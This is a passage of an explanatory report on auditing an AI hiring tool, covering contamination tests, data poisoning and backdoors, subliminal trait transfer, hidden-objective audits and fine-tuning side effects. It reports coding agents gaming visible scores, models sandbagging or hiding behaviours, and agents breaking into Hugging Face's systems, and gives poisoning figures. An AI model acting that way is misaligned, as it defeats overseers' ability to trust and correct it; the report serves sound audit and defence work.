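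The obvious substitutes don't work well. Texts from after the training cutoff differ in topic and style. Unpublished drafts of the same text can also fail, as Zhang and colleagues show with a counterexample. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because its training data included reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Applications have a similar problem, since the training data may include a public profile describing an applicant's career but not the CV itself.

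Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flag texts that merely resemble a training example. If two school-leavers fill in the same CV template and only one of the CVs is in the training data, the test could easily flag both.

### Pooling evidence from a whole test

An auditor mainly wants to know whether many of the test cases leaked, which is easier to determine than whether one particular case did. If texts the model has seen have a slightly lower loss on average, the difference is easier to detect over hundreds of texts because the random variation between them partly cancels out. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when it pools many documents in this way.

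Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how much leakage such a test can find. For an 80 percent chance of detection with a 5 percent false alarm rate,

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

where m is the number of test cases and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen texts, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best AUC in OLMo-Detect, 0.68, corresponds to an e of about 0.66. With 400 applications, the smallest detectable share is then 19 percent. It rises to 27 percent if the auditor has only 400 unseen applications to compare them with. To detect a leak of 5 percent, the auditor would need about 5,700 applications even with an unlimited supply of unseen ones.

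A test of 400 applications can find "no evidence of contamination" even if 60 of them have leaked. Shihab and colleagues say that a negative result can be interpreted only if the auditor also reports what the test could have detected. Their formula for choosing a sample size is only a rough guide. Its recommendations were wrong in all nine cases they checked, and simulating the planned test worked better.

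Pooling also needs comparison texts of the same kind that the model has never seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three dataset-level methods on 25 models, and the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60 percent. The method that did best under controlled conditions wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had been trained on parts of two public tests, perhaps because the parts it compared differed in difficulty or style. It also failed to detect that seven medical models had been trained on a set of medical exam questions. Some of its other misses involved small fine-tuning datasets, so an auditor can't assume that it would detect the vendor's data.

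Most of these methods need the probabilities of individual tokens, but the hiring tool returns only a score. For closed models, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends a test by Oren and colleagues, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test file in its published order than in shuffled order. This works only if the model trained on the file as a whole. Fine-tuning services usually treat each application as a separate example, so the model would not learn the order.

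*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) offers a method for testing closed models by cutting out their written reasoning. It needs roughly 200 to 500 questions with known answers, or about 1,000 without. The method would be of little help with a hiring tool that writes only a score, since there is no reasoning to cut out.

### When a test can prove that a model saw the data

Zhang and colleagues describe a sound alternative that requires some preparation. Before anyone trains on a dataset, its owner picks a marker at random from a large set of possible markers and adds it to the data. Later, an auditor ranks all the possible markers by how little they surprise the model. If the model never trained on the real one, it has no reason to prefer it, so

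false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

where N is the number of possible markers and k is the lowest rank that the auditor accepts as evidence.

The retailer could hide a random six-digit number in its archive of applications, where only software would read it. If the model later ranks that number among the 1,000 most probable of the million possibilities, the chance of this happening by accident is at most 0.1 percent. Because the retailer chose the number at random, the auditor can calculate this chance without retraining the model. The number should be meaningless, because it must not influence anything else the model might read.

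A marker can detect only training that happens after its owner inserts it, and checking for it requires access to token probabilities. Failing to find it proves little, since the developer's cleaning software may have deleted it or the model may not have memorised text that appeared only once in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, a statistical pattern of word choices that the owner spreads through the text. The other is the model reproducing a long, distinctive passage that is not in the prompt, as ERNIE did with HumanEval. The auditor should still check for innocent explanations. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, all four models appeared to recite 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun understanding. But its questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by slightly changing the other. Reciting a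 test is also not evidence of cheating, because copies of public tests are all over the internet.

### Designing a test the model has not seen

The most direct way to avoid most of these statistical problems is to use test cases that did not exist when the developer trained the model. The date on which the provider fixed the snapshot is a safer boundary than the published cutoff date, since Zhang and colleagues note that the published date may be inaccurate and that some developers use later data in post-training. New cases can still resemble old ones, and a tool that can search the web may look up the answer. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, warns that models can find the known fix for an old software bug online instead of working it out, and recommends controlling what models can access and reporting the test setup.

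A private test set stays unseen by the model for longer than a public one, but only if its owner keeps it from the people and software that tune the model. In *Chasing the Public Score*, simulated users repeatedly asked AI coding agents to improve a visible score. In 403 of 1,326 runs, the agents raised that score through shortcuts that did not improve the hidden results. Sending private cases to a provider's API also exposes them, so the contract should forbid the provider from training on them.

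Auditors can also change old questions so that a memorised answer no longer fits. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, does this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from another test, DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran both versions in November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks but 62.5 percent of the changed ones, a fall of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro did better on both versions, but its score fell further, by 15.8 points, from 83.8 to 68 percent.

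DeepSWE had come out only in July, when the blog post *DeepSWE and the End of Benchmark Saturation* (2026) presented its 113 tasks as free of contamination. The falls are large, but memorisation may not explain all of them, because the changes may have made some tasks harder. A model known never to have seen DeepSWE would be a useful comparison.

In 9 of 63 tasks on another programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden grading code, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so in one. For example, when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the grader checks. A musician could roughly guess those ranges, so the comparison with the earlier model is more convincing than any single example.

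Rewording can also make a test more realistic. *Saving SWE-Bench*, from Microsoft, rewrote formal bug reports as short requests like those programmers type into a chat window, and found that the original tests significantly overestimated some models' abilities. The difference may be partly due to the new requests being vaguer, but this hardly matters to an auditor if real users write such requests.

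For the hiring tool, the retailer's recent applications are the best source of test data. They are new and private, and they come from the people the tool screens. They are less useful for comparing tools across companies, since another retailer would have different applicants.

### A test plan for the hiring tool

The provider froze the base model on 14 August 2026, and the vendor's fine-tuned version dates from 3 November. By the audit on 12 January 2027, the retailer has received about 2,300 applications that neither company can have used in training, if the dates in the snapshot names are correct.

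1. **Draw the sample from all new applications.** The auditor picks at random from everything received after 3 November, including the applications the tool rejected. Two experienced recruiters who cannot see the tool's scores judge each one until they have agreed on 400 qualified applicants. Recruiters who made the decisions in the fine-tuning data should not do this, because the tool may have learned their habits.

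2. **Search for past applicants.** People often apply to the same shop twice. The retailer supplied the 12,000 applications for fine-tuning, so it can compare them with the new ones without the vendor's help. The auditor looks for identical files, matching names or email addresses, and shared wording. Shi and colleagues treated a text as unseen if less than 20 percent of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, which is a reasonable starting point. The auditor should first remove the standard questions on the application form, or every application will match. The vendor should also confirm in writing whether it used other customers' applications.

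3. **Report repeat applicants separately.** Memorisation can hurt them as well as help them, because the tool learned what a recruiter decided last time. Suppose 60 of the 400 have applied before, and the tool wrongly rejects 15 of them and 31 of the other 340. The overall error rate is 11.5 percent, but it is 25 percent for repeat applicants and 9 percent for new ones. Someone who has gained experience since a first rejection would be badly served by this tool.

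4. **Measure memorisation directly.** The auditor runs 400 applications from the fine-tuning data and 400 that the vendor held back from the same months, and compares how often the tool agrees with the recruiters' original decisions. Both groups share the same recruiters and season, so a clear difference points to memorisation. With agreement of around 90 percent, a gap of less than about 4 points could be chance. If the vendor held nothing back, the retailer should require it to do so next time.

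5. **Change some old applications.** The auditor takes 50 successful applications from the fine-tuning data and alters one decisive fact, such as removing weekend availability for a job that requires it. A tool that still passes many of them may be recalling the old decision, though it may also be ignoring availability altogether. Making the same change to 50 new applications helps to tell these apart.

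6. **Protect the cases.** The auditor switches off web search unless the tool normally uses it, and checks that the prompt contains no past decisions about the same people. The vendor receives the overall results but not the applications or the recruiters' judgements. The auditor keeps some new applications unused for a later test, and the retailer adds a random marker to its archive before the next round of fine-tuning.

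7. **State what remains unknown.** The audit report gives the dates of the applications, the overlap found with the fine-tuning data, and the results for repeat and new applicants. If the auditor also ran a membership test, the report states the smallest leak it could have detected and calls a borderline result unresolved.

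## Testing for unwanted behaviour learned from unknown data

Testing the hiring tool on fresh applications gives the auditor a fair estimate of how it treats ordinary applicants, but much less information about how it reacts to something rare, such as a phrase that appears in one CV in a million. The model could have learned such a reaction from any document in its training data. That data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, so no one has read most of it, even at the provider.

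Some unwanted behaviour comes from accidental patterns in the data, like the recruiters' preference for a nearby college. People can also plant it on purpose, which security researchers call data poisoning. A model trained on another model's output can also pick up that model's unwanted behaviour, even if the output looks harmless.

### Planting a behaviour with 250 documents

Attackers often poison training data to give a model a backdoor. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters, which makes it do what the attacker wanted. Researchers had previously assumed in their studies that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, large models are harder to poison because they train on more data.

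Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. After training, they gave the models 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured how random the continuations were.

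The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When the researchers taught a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

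Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as leaking data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into a product.

### From a web page to a finished model

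An attacker first has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. In a sample from Common Crawl, 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the usual quality filters:

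0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot of work by hand but feasible with automated posting.

The evidence on whether a planted behaviour survives later training is mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and used only clean data after that. In one version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily come up in normal work. The model with 4 billion weights produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the prompts with such a path, compared with 13.1 percent for the model with 0.6 billion weights.

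Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. An auditor who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect anything. The 0.1 percent amounts to about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but the attack still worked some of the time with about 500,000 tokens.

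In other experiments, later training on clean data weakened or switched off planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, left about 40 percent of the effect in a model with 65 million weights but under 15 percent in one with 709 million. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean training on people's preferences between answers switched off a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of training.

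Clean training may correct a general preference more easily than a reaction to a trigger that is absent from the clean data. That would explain the difference between Hu's results and Graf's, but not why clean training switched off the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning*. Until someone can predict which behaviours survive clean training, an assessor should give little weight to a provider's assurance that later training would have removed any problem.

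### Traits that pass between models

A poisoned document at least contains something to search for. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
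2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it tends to answer "cat".

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistently in open models. The effect matters to auditors because providers train new models partly on the output of old ones, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-6 Astra. If the older model had an unwanted trait, someone could read all the data it generated and find nothing wrong.

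Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. In the open models they studied, it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, it named them in 12.9 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent. An auditor who queries the vendor's fine-tuned model without its usual system prompt could therefore miss a trait that affects every applicant.

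The number lists also seem to pass on traits only between related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But ordinary text can pass a trait beyond related models. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told Google's Gemma 3 to feel positively about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or an AI judge found a reference to the target. Typical remaining answers were "59°" and "A software intermediary."

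Student models from other companies still picked up the preference. Draganov and colleagues measured the attack's success rate by asking the student models about their favourites. With Reagan as the target, the rate was 96 percent for a Qwen model and 74 percent for a Llama model, compared with zero after training on clean data. They tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model paraphrase every answer, and none reliably stopped the attack. Even a judge given an exact description of how the attack worked could not filter it out.

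In most of the experiments, these attackers had a big advantage because they had poisoned the whole fine-tuning dataset. When the researchers diluted it with clean examples, the share of poisoned examples determined the effect. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues, however, had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and the share hardly did. An assessor therefore can't dismiss a suspicious source just because it supplied a small share of the data or only a few documents.

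*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested, and presented a method for detecting and preventing it without making the model worse at the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through only the scores that the first gives to the second's answers. They detected no transfer when the two models were built on different base models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits over several generations of models and found that they usually faded or held steady.

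None of these experiments involved hiring, but they give a reason to ask the vendor whether any AI model wrote or scored examples in the fine-tuning data. For the retailer's tool, the answer should be no, because recruiters made the decisions.

### What a clean test rules out

If a behaviour occurs on a share p of all inputs, the chance that n randomly drawn test cases all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

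(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on such cases is below 0.1 percent. That sounds reassuring, but it is weak evidence about rarer behaviour. If the behaviour appears on one input in a million, the chance that 3,000 cases include it is

1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 percent.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million behaviour |
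|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 3 percent |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 95 percent |

A one-in-a-million accident hardly matters to the retailer, which receives 12,000 applications a year and would expect about one every 83 years. A vendor that screens 10 million applications a year for all its customers would expect about ten every year.

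The calculation fails if someone knows the trigger, because it assumes that future inputs arrive in the same way as the test cases. A person who knows that a certain phrase guarantees an interview will put it in every application. For that person, the failure rate could be 100 percent, and no random sample of past applications can rule this out.

The auditor also has to recognise a failure. Gibberish output is easy to spot, but a rejection caused by a hidden bias looks like any other rejection. The tool already wrongly rejects about 10 percent of qualified applicants, so one more wrongful rejection would not stand out.

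Changing one detail at a time solves much of this problem. Suppose the auditor suspects that the tool penalises applicants who mention a trade union, and one applicant in 2,000 does. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain only one or two mentions. The auditor can instead add a mention to all 3,000 and compare each decision with the original, so every application tests the suspicion. The tool's scores vary a little from call to call, so the auditor should also run the unchanged applications twice to see how many decisions change by chance. This method is cheap and powerful, but it only works if the auditor knows what to suspect.

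### Searching for a trigger

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular trigger can try a long list of possible ones. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 models with backdoors to test how well such searches work. They assumed that the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data. For each of 28 combinations of model and attack, they inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts. They ranked the tokens by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour.

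The true trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 cases. But the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and an auditor would include it only by luck. Testing even that list takes 3.6 million queries, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion possible pairs. Three automated methods that searched for a trigger without a list never found the true one.

False alarms were also common. On one Llama model, half of the random strings overcame the model's refusals at least 53 percent of the time. On a Qwen model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random strings changed the label. So a string that causes bad behaviour may show only that the model is easily disrupted, which is also worth reporting. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false triggers with a further test, but that test required the model's weights.

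Other scanners use memorisation by letting the model write freely and looking for fragments of poisoned training data in the output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the same calculation as before, 13 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

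These scanners also depend on the model having a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected how they handled a whole task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 freely written passages was related to the planted behaviour. A hiring tool seems more likely to have a bias across a whole class of applications than a secret trigger phrase, so a clean scan would give the retailer little assurance.

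### Audits for hidden objectives

Some audits start without a specific behaviour to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting flaws in the way its training rewarded it. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three of the four found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes their success to having access to the weights and training data, and reports that the team with only API access failed.

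People who argue for deeper access often cite this result, but the experiment was small. If one team was going to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with only an API. The comparison also does not separate access to weights from access to training data, so it cannot show which helped more.

Automated auditors can repeat such games many times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for instance, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Further training taught the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and wrote ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model for each set of tools.

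The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal workings did worse. One that pushed models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

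More runs would help less than the averages suggest, because the agent found some behaviours almost every time and others hardly ever. With ordinary chat, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely noticed the model's special treatment of Anthropic researchers. That behaviour is the closest to discrimination in hiring, because it depends on who the user is. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed this special treatment in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on some versions, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

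The success rates also come without a false alarm rate. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. An auditor should treat each guess as unconfirmed and test it on new cases. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind current models, so agents built on newer models may do better.

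Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which API access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor with white-box access can examine a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats training data as a separate kind of access, and reports that companies currently give outsiders very little of either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an intermediate level of access, typical of companies that deploy someone else's model. These companies have the prompts, logs and retrieved documents, but not the base model's weights or training data. An auditor working with the hiring tool's vendor would usually have this level of access.

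Supporters of relying on outcome tests argue that applicants are affected by the tool's decisions rather than its weights, so if it treats men and women equally on a large and suitable set of applications, how it does so matters little. Companies also have reasons to refuse deeper access, including trade secrets and the privacy of people in the data. Critics reply that an outcome test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and that a company could prepare for it.

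Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps with different audit tasks. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the auditors' size, access to the audited model and number of queries.

More queries helped most in measuring the gap in average predictions between two groups. They reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone.

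The result was different when the auditor had to detect cheating, in which the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and seeing the hidden layers raised it further. The models were tiny, with five inputs, so the effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

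The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internals, the average AUC was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. Using more layers barely improved the result. Access to the internals helped much less with kinds of lies that were not in the auditor's own training examples. On these, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access.

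The evidence supports using outcome tests to measure how often a behaviour occurs, such as how often the tool rejects qualified women. These tests cannot rule out that the tool misbehaves on some input. The results from *AuditBench* and the lie detectors suggest that white-box access cannot rule this out either. Training data are valuable mainly because an auditor can learn from them what to suspect, but *Phantom Transfer* shows that even a careful reader of the data can miss a trait.

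"API access" can also mean very different things. The best methods in *AuditBench* worked without the weights, but they required an auditor to be able to make the model continue plain text or start its answer with chosen words. Draganov and colleagues could choose the start of an answer only with open-weight models. A tool that returns only a score gives an auditor much less access. For many audits, permission to query the fine-tuned model directly would be more useful than access to its weights, and a provider has less reason to refuse it.

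Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A retailer's auditor is unlikely to get better terms from a provider.

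### What the retailer's auditor can do

The auditor can make up for some of this with the fine-tuning data, which the retailer supplied. Suppose a job-coaching service put the same unusual sentence into the CVs of 60 strong applicants, and recruiters passed 57 of them. The tool may have learned to reward the sentence itself, even if nobody intended it, and the service's weaker clients would then benefit too.

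To look for such cases, the auditor lists phrases that appear in at least 20 of the 12,000 applications and have an unusually high or low pass rate. Many will be legitimate, such as a mention of weekend availability, and some will stand out by chance. The auditor adds each remaining phrase to 300 applications that the tool rejected. If none of them now passes, the phrase would make fewer than about 1 percent of similar applications pass. To test phrases that might turn an acceptance into a rejection, the auditor adds them to applications that the tool accepted.

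The auditor cannot inspect the provider's pretraining data but can limit what a hidden behaviour could do. The backdoor in Hu's experiments was dangerous because the model could run commands on a computer. The hiring tool only needs to return a number, so the vendor can prevent it from running commands, sending messages or opening web pages. The vendor can also remove CV text that a human reader would not see, such as white letters on a white background, because an applicant who knew a trigger would probably want to hide it from the recruiter.

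## Approving a declared update or fine-tuned version

The hiring tool that an auditor tests in January may well change before June, sometimes at the retailer's request. Suppose recruiters notice that the tool tends to reject people with a gap of more than a year in their work history, many of them parents and carers. The vendor offers to fine-tune a new version so that a gap no longer counts against an applicant. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for every application, so it can also change decisions about applicants without gaps. Testing the new version only on applicants with gaps would miss those changes.

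### How fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour

Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a company can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Harmful examples did the most damage, but common, harmless datasets also weakened it somewhat.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. In the original tests, training on the same insecure code didn't either when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley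 and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention mattered, since giving a teacher flawed code on request implies no malice.

Other researchers have since reproduced the effect, but its size varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), training on insecure code caused significant misalignment in 28 percent of runs, while training on reckless medical advice caused it in all 12 models. For *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored the change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). Each model's average ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear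 relation to model size. An assessor therefore can't assume that a fine-tuning recipe found safe on one model will be safe on another.

Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual test for emergent misalignment, a set of eight general questions, can miss a change that would matter a great deal in hiring. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but their average discrimination score rose by 0.18.

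Fine-tuning on ordinary medical material is a closer comparison, because the vendor's data are not malicious. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), the safety scores of two Qwen models fell after medical fine-tuning, one from 5.60 to 4.50 and the other from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of one of these models did worse than the original on every safety measure and amplified demographic bias. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a medical model called UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while three other medical models were less safe than theirs.

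A model's average risk score can also stay about the same after fine-tuning while its specific risks change. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three medical models with their general counterparts, and all six had average risk scores between 1.24 and 1.43 on a five-point scale. But each medical model showed less of at least one specific risk, such as mentioning high-alert drugs, and some made more severely overconfident statements.

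### Remedies that can hide the problem

Several remedies work well on standard tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and recommends mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the fine-tuning data. For ordinary fine-tuning, *RefusalGuard* (2026) presents a method that preserves refusals of harmful requests but slightly reduces performance on the new task.

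Dubiński and colleagues give a good reason not to rely on standard tests alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When the researchers used a system prompt to request answers in a code template, the rate was 25 percent. Further training on 10,000 good conversations greatly reduced the problem but did not quite remove it.

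This is another reason for the auditor to test the hiring tool with real applications in the tool's own prompt, since these inputs resemble its fine-tuning data.

### Comparing the old and new versions

The retailer can approve an update in four steps:

1. **State the intended change.** Before training, the vendor writes down which applications the update is for, what should happen to them, and how much change elsewhere is acceptable.
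2. **Run both versions on the same applications.** The old version keeps making the real decisions, while the new one scores the same people in the background.
3. **Compare the decisions one by one.** The auditor separates changes the vendor intended from all the others.
4. **Approve, limit or reject.** Limiting means using the new version only for the applications it was made for.

The third step requires comparing results on individual questions as well as averages. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examined two version updates of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Overall accuracy rose because gains on some questions outweighed losses on others. Results changed reliably on 21 percent of questions in one update and 28 percent in the other. Running each question only once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and the paper recommends at least three runs.

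Single cases can also mislead, because one changed answer may be due to chance. *CASPER* (2026) supports comparing slices, which are groups of related cases. In the hiring example, a slice could be applicants over fifty, applicants for night shifts, or people applying for a first job.

The auditor should also compare the output format of the old and new versions. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some Claude versions wrapped their results in extra data or added explanations to a reply that should have contained only code. If a new hiring model writes "74 out of 100" where the old one wrote "74", the vendor's software may fail to read a valid score.

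### Declaring where an update may act

The AI Act and the FDA both allow for changes that a company declares in advance, but neither provides a statistical test of whether an update stayed within its declared scope. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) propose one based on a declared change envelope, which is the set of inputs on which an update may change decisions. The retailer's envelope would be every application with a gap of more than a year, which software can identify from the dates on the form.

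The vendor writes the rule in a file and publishes the file's hash before training begins, so anyone can later check that the rule hasn't changed. Without this commitment, the vendor could wait to see which decisions had changed and declare exactly those applications as the scope. The vendor could still declare that the update may affect everyone, so the audit report must state what share of all applications the envelope covers. The file should also state the acceptable error. Usama and Qadir left it out of their file and had to compensate with a stricter test.

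The quantity to test is the out-of-scope change rate, which Usama and Qadir call leakage. It is the share of decisions outside the envelope that differ between the two versions. Every changed decision is either inside the envelope or outside it, so if m is the envelope's share of applications,

total change = m × in-scope rate + (1 − m) × out-of-scope rate

Suppose 10 percent of applicants have a gap, and the update changes 30 percent of decisions about them and 2 percent of decisions about everyone else:

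0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048

The total is 4.8 percent, or 48 of the month's 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 have a gap and 18 do not. A bad update might change only 3 percent of decisions about people with gaps and 5 percent of the rest. Its total is also 4.8 percent, but 45 of the 48 people are outside the group the update was meant to affect. A limit on total change therefore cannot distinguish between the two updates.

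### How far ordinary updates spread

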